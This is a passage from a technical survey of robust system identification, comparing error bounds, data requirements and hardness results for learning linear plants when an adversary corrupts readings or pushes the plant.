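| Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi | Alters readings at times picked without seeing the data | One trajectory, strictly stable plant, k nonzero entries in A | 1/k² | √(nε) | k² steps per altered reading | No matching bound for the error in A alone |
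| ℓ1-norm estimator, *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* | Pushes the plant with probability p | No other noise, pushes spread in every direction | p < 1/2 | 0 | n/(p(1 − 2p)²) | Limit of one half |
| Huber estimator, Kim and Lavaei | Pushes the plant with probability p | No other noise, known basis functions | p < 1/2 | μn²/(p(1 − 2p)) | n⁵ | Limit of one half |
| Offline policy learning, Ye and colleagues | Changes rewards or next states | Linear MDP, best possible coverage | 1/d | dε | d/ε² | Floor of order dε |

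The next table sets every constant to one and takes ε = 0.01, p = 0.3, κ = 1, μ = 0.1, k = n and d = n.

| Guarantee | Tolerated, n = 10 | Tolerated, n = 100 | Floor, n = 10 | Floor, n = 100 | Data, n = 10 | Data, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering for a mean | Constant | Constant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* | Constant | Constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 million | 100 million |
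| Adil and colleagues | Constant | Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.32 | No guarantee | 100 per altered reading | 10,000 per altered reading |
| ℓ1-norm estimator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 210 | 2,100 |
| Huber estimator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 83 | 8,300 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Offline policy learning | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |

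The ratio between n = 10 and n = 100 is the most reliable part of this table, because the unknown constant that multiplies both figures cancels in the ratio. The individual figures are much less useful. A floor of 83 gives no information about a matrix whose norm is below 1. The n⁵ bound gives 100,000 steps for ten states, far more than Kim and Lavaei's simulations needed.

The methods cannot be ranked by these numbers either, because the numbers measure different things. The regression rows of the table give bounds on the prediction error for one row of A. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi bound the Frobenius norm of the error in the whole matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last row of the table gives a loss of reward, out of a possible total of 1. The adversaries also differ, so a method that needs 210 steps against pushes on the plant may fail against a single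 forged reading.

### Plants that are hard to learn from clean data

Tsiamis and Pappas, in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, call a class of plants easy if the number of samples needed grows polynomially with n, and hard if it grows exponentially for every algorithm. Plants in which noise directly drives every state are easy, and least squares is enough to learn them. Plants can be hard when the noise or the input directly drives only a few states and reaches the others through weak couplings.

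Take a chain in which noise of variance 1 enters only the first and last states:

x₁(t+1) = a x₂(t) + w₁(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.5 xᵢ₊₁(t) for i from 2 to n − 1

xₙ(t+1) = wₙ(t)

Suppose a is the only unknown. The signal halves at every link, so x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5^(n−2), and after T steps the estimate of a has a standard error of about 1/(0.5^(n−2)√T). Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 steps when n = 2, about 6.6 million when n = 10, and about 10⁶¹ when n = 100.

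The relevant property is the controllability index, the number of steps inputs and noise need to be able to move the state in every direction. In the chain, it is n − 1. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the sample requirement of least squares is at most exponential in this index, provided the plant is not too close to being uncontrollable. Plants with a small index are therefore easy to learn, while those with a large index may be hard. If the couplings can be arbitrarily weak, no single finite number of samples is enough for every plant in the class.

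An operator who can apply larger inputs to the last state can restore a standard deviation of 1 at x₂, but the inputs must be 256 times as large when n = 10 and about 3 × 10²⁹ times as large when n = 100.

With corrupted data, weak excitation also raises the error floor. The floor of 0.083 derived earlier, for 5% false records and a starting state with standard deviation 1, would be about 21 if excitation were as weak as at x₂ in the ten-state chain. Most theorems on corrupted data exclude such plants by assuming that excitation in every direction has at least some strength λ. Their bounds can then seem to depend only mildly on n, because the rest of the dependence is contained in λ.

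Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that when the plant is unstable, and the operator cannot reset it or start from a stabilising controller, every controller's worst-case regret is exponential in n, even without noise. In their hard example the input reaches every state at once, so the controllability index is 1 and weak coupling does not cause the exponential regret.

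The lower-bound proof draws the system matrix A at random. The controller learns how A acts only along directions the state has already visited. In each new direction, A moves the state in a way that earlier measurements could not fully predict, and the input can cancel only the predictable part. With high probability, the squared length of the unpredictable part at least doubles at every step. After n/8 steps, where n is the state dimension, the cost is at least 2^(n/8 − 1), whereas a controller that knew A would have kept it constant. This bound is small at n = 10, but at n = 200 it reaches about 17 million within 25 steps.

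Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm with an exponential start-up cost, so the lower bound is nearly tight. The algorithm applies input pulses so large that bounded adversarial disturbances hardly affect the estimates. It is not known whether smaller inputs could achieve the same regret. The adaptive methods of Fallah and colleagues avoid this cost because they assume a stabilising controller is available from the start.

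Ho expects the largest excursion of the state to behave similarly. For one unknown coefficient between −Δ and Δ, the best guarantee was 1 + Δ. With n states, his preliminary analysis suggests roughly one such excursion per direction, which would make the largest excursion grow like Δⁿ, or about 1,000 for Δ = 2 and ten states. This is a conjecture for systems with bounded disturbances and truthful readings.

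### When fast algorithms need more data

When the covariance is unknown, about n/ε² records are enough for robust regression to reach an error of order ε if the computer may take exponential time, but the polynomial-time method in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* needs about n²/ε². That method first estimates the covariance matrix, which has 5,050 separate entries for 100 states. It then uses the estimate to rescale the states and runs a regression that works when the covariance is known.

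The evidence that this gap is real comes from the statistical-query model. An algorithm in this model submits a bounded function, such as a clipped product of two state variables, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within some tolerance, without access to individual records. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 records, since an average of that many has an error of about 0.01. The algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation that were recent when the paper came out all fit this model.

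In the proof, the regression vector points in an unknown direction. Honest records have an unusual distribution along that direction, and the adversary adds false records so that, for every value of the outcome, the mixture matches a standard Gaussian in its first three moments. An algorithm that checks only means, variances or skewness therefore cannot detect the direction. To find it, a statistical-query algorithm must either try exponentially many directions or estimate averages so precisely that each would require about n² records. The construction works for a regression vector of length about √ε, so no fast statistical-query algorithm with far fewer than n² records can get its error below that order.

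This argument requires the covariance to be unknown, as it normally is in control, because a learner who knew the variance of the uncorrupted data in every direction could notice the compensation.

Adil and colleagues extend the result to states with condition number κ, where the barrier is √(εκ), which their algorithm reaches. But the lower bound on records per query is n² divided by √κ and by a factor exponential in 1/ε. If the constant in that exponent is one, the bound is less than one record for 100 states and ε = 0.05. The theorem is informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log n, so for a plant of moderate size it suggests a trend but rules out very little.

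When εκ is large, the known fast algorithms that use about n records have no guarantee. Evidence on how many records this case requires comes from algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which appear to need at least about the smaller of nε²κ² and n²ε² records to do much better than the trivial estimate of zero. For κ below √n, no known efficient algorithm works with that few records.

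Both kinds of evidence rule out only particular families of algorithms, so a fast algorithm outside those families could still exist.

Exact trimming is also computationally hard. Least trimmed squares looks for the s rows whose removal leaves the best least-squares fit. With 100 rows, 5 of them false, there are about 75 million sets to try. With 1,000 rows, 50 of them false, there are about 10⁸⁵. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) reports that the problem is equivalent to one known to be NP-hard, although polynomial-time algorithms exist for a single regressor. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) proves that approximation is also NP-hard, even with some slack in both the fit and the number of rows removed.

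Exact trimming becomes harder to compute mainly as the number of regressors grows. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, 2026) studies a version that caps large residuals and searches for the optimum by branch and bound. If the number of regressors is fixed, the search tree grows only polynomially with the number of rows. With 5,000 rows and 20 regressors, the solver came within 1% of the optimum in a minute, while competing methods did not in an hour. Each row of A has one coefficient per state, so exact trimming may be practical for a plant with 20 states, but this result gives no reason to expect it to work for 200.

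The NP-hardness results concern worst-case data, so on their own they are weak evidence that the problem is hard for a plant driven by random noise. The statistical-query result concerns Gaussian data in which a fraction of the records are false. Filtering avoids the search for the best set of records to remove.

### Requirements that come from the proof

Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi prove what they believe to be the first error bound for learning a linear plant from one adversarially corrupted trajectory. Their estimator first drops every transition with an entry above a threshold r. It then gives each remaining transition its own correction vector u(t) and minimises

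Σ ½‖x̃(t+1) − A x̃(t) − u(t)‖₂² + λ Σ ‖u(t)‖₂

where λ here is the price per unit of correction. The second sum keeps most corrections at zero. If A has k nonzero entries, the squared Frobenius error is at most of order k/T + ns/T, apart from logarithms.

The term ns/T arises because the theorem bounds the error in A together with the error in the corrections. Each altered reading can require corrections with n unknown entries, so the rate is probably close to the best possible for the combined task. For A alone, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect s²/T² in place of s/T, as in regression with independent records. This would lower the floor tenfold at ε = 0.01, but they consider it far from straightforward to prove for dependent data.

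The proof also needs T to be at least of order k²s, which limits the corrupted share to about 1/k². With 100 states, that is about one reading in 10,000 if each row has one nonzero entry, and one in 100 million if the matrix is full. The paper describes the square on k as an artefact of the argument that keeps the prediction error of every sparse candidate away from zero. A remark after the theorem states the requirement without the factor s, which would remove the limit on the corrupted share, but the theorem itself includes the factor.

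Their simulations suggest that the requirement is too strict. The plants had 50 states and k = 150, so the theorem requires more than 22,500 steps to cover even one altered reading. The longest trajectory had 800 steps, with up to 10% of the readings altered by heavy-tailed random errors. Most of the robust estimators still improved as T grew and did better than least squares. At 10% corruption, the best was a relaxation of trimmed least squares that has no error bound. The simulations did not test a deliberate adversary, so they show only that the requirement is too strict for random errors like these.

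### Structures that help

Sparsity reduces k, which lowers the sampling error and raises the tolerated share, but it does not lower the floor √(nε), which does not depend on k. The theorem also requires that the absolute values of the estimate's entries sum to no more than those of the true matrix, so the learner must know the true matrix's sum. Sparsity also depends on the choice of state variables. A network of tanks may have a sparse A when each state is the level in one tank, but A may become full after a change of coordinates.

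A change of coordinates does not change the rank of the state matrix A. In a system with 100 states, A has 975 free parameters if its rank is 5, compared with 10,000 if it is unrestricted. The estimators of Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi accept any convex constraint on A, including one that favours low rank, but their error bound covers only the sparse case. Low rank is also a strong assumption about a physical plant, because most directions of the state must then have no effect on the next state. If all the states of a plant decay slowly, A has full rank.

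Sharing models among nearly identical plants helps at large n only if dishonest participants are rare. Under Fallah and colleagues' bound, the earlier cluster of 18 honest and 2 dishonest participants gains nothing at 100 states, whereas a cluster of 99 honest and 1 dishonest reduces the leading regret factor to about 0.14.

Guarantees that rely on protected channels depend least on the number of states, n. For one input, a past window of n steps and a plan of 20 steps, DeePC needs at least 79 input values for 10 states and 439 for 100. This count assumes no noise. The protected outputs must also determine the whole state, which may require many protected sensors in a large plant.

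### Certain combinations of uncertain parameters

Data that cannot determine the whole model may still determine some combination of its parameters. Suppose a noiseless plant follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t). An engineer runs five one-step trials, choosing the starting state and input for each, and an adversary may have altered at most one of the recorded results.

| Trials | Starting state | Input | Recorded next state | What the trial measures |
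|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 each time | a − b |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | a |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | b |

The first three trials agree, so a − b is 0.3. Trials 4 and 5 together would make it 0.1, so one of them is false. Either a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, or a = 1 and b = 0.7. The engineer cannot tell which, and so does not know whether the plant is stable without control. Yet the feedback u(t) = −x(t) stabilizes the plant in both cases, because the loop coefficient is a − b = 0.3.

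Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. If the adversary may alter s results, a linear combination of the parameters is certain exactly when the remaining trials still determine it after any 2s trials are deleted. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the redundancy condition of Yan and colleagues, which is that two rival explanations can each fit all but s of the results. In the example, deleting trials 4 and 5 leaves only a − b determined, and deleting any other pair leaves at least one of the first three trials, so only a − b is certain.

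How much can still be determined about the parameters depends on the design of the experiment. Halder and colleagues prove that if the m trials use independent Gaussian starting states, all n parameters can be determined with certainty when the number of altered results, s, is at most (m − n)/2, and no combination of them can be when s is larger. With 120 trials, the limit is 55 altered results for 10 parameters and 10 altered results for 100 parameters.

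Measuring parameters one at a time can be far more fragile than measuring mixtures of them. In one simulation, 3,600 measurements each picked one of 512 components at random. With eight altered results, only one component could still be determined with certainty, and with nine, none could. By the same study's formula, 3,600 Gaussian measurements of 512 parameters would tolerate 1,544 altered results. If s results are altered, repeating a few chosen trials more than 2s times each protects the quantities that matter most, while mixed measurements protect every parameter until s passes a limit, after which they protect none.

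This guarantee concerns the information in the data, and using it can take a lot of computation. The recovery method looks for the parameters that disagree with the fewest results, and for an arbitrary design, even computing which combinations of parameters are certain is NP-hard. Repeated trials of orthogonal components are an exception, because counting the repetitions is enough.

The rule also assumes that the recorded starting states and inputs are correct and that there is no noise. It suits trials whose settings the engineer controls, or cases where the adversary disturbs the plant but the sensors remain accurate. If the adversary falsifies readings along a trajectory, it corrupts the recorded starting states as well as the results.

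### Open questions

The limits of the single-trajectory theorem mark out several problems:

- Suppose an adversary alters εT readings of one trajectory from a strictly stable plant with Gaussian noise. Can a polynomial-time estimator reach an error of order ε, apart from logarithms, without a factor that grows with n? The proved floor is √(nε). The two-plant argument does not settle the matter for single readings.
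- Does any such bound hold if the adversary sees the trajectory before picking which readings to alter? The guarantee of Kanakeri and Mitra covers only whole trajectories. For single readings, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi note that the dependence between states breaks the standard analysis of the more refined filters.
- What replaces the bound when the plant is only marginally stable? On clean data, least squares still works there. The corrupted-data theorem needs a trajectory length proportional to the fourth power of a stability constant, which for one state is 1/(1 − a). That power is 10,000 at a = 0.9 and 100 million at a = 0.99.
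- Can a learner identify a partly observed plant when a share of the stored outputs is false and no clean log exists? The guarantees described earlier for learning from outputs concern pushes on the plant, with truthful sensors.
- Can a fast estimator for one trajectory adapt to an unknown ε? The settings of the penalised estimator above do not contain s, although they do depend on the noise level and the plant's stability. A valid error radius is a harder demand, because it requires a limit on ε from outside the data.
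- For a nonlinear plant, can a learner choose the basis functions from the corrupted log itself and still bound the error? A false reading could then distort the choice of functions as well as their coefficients.
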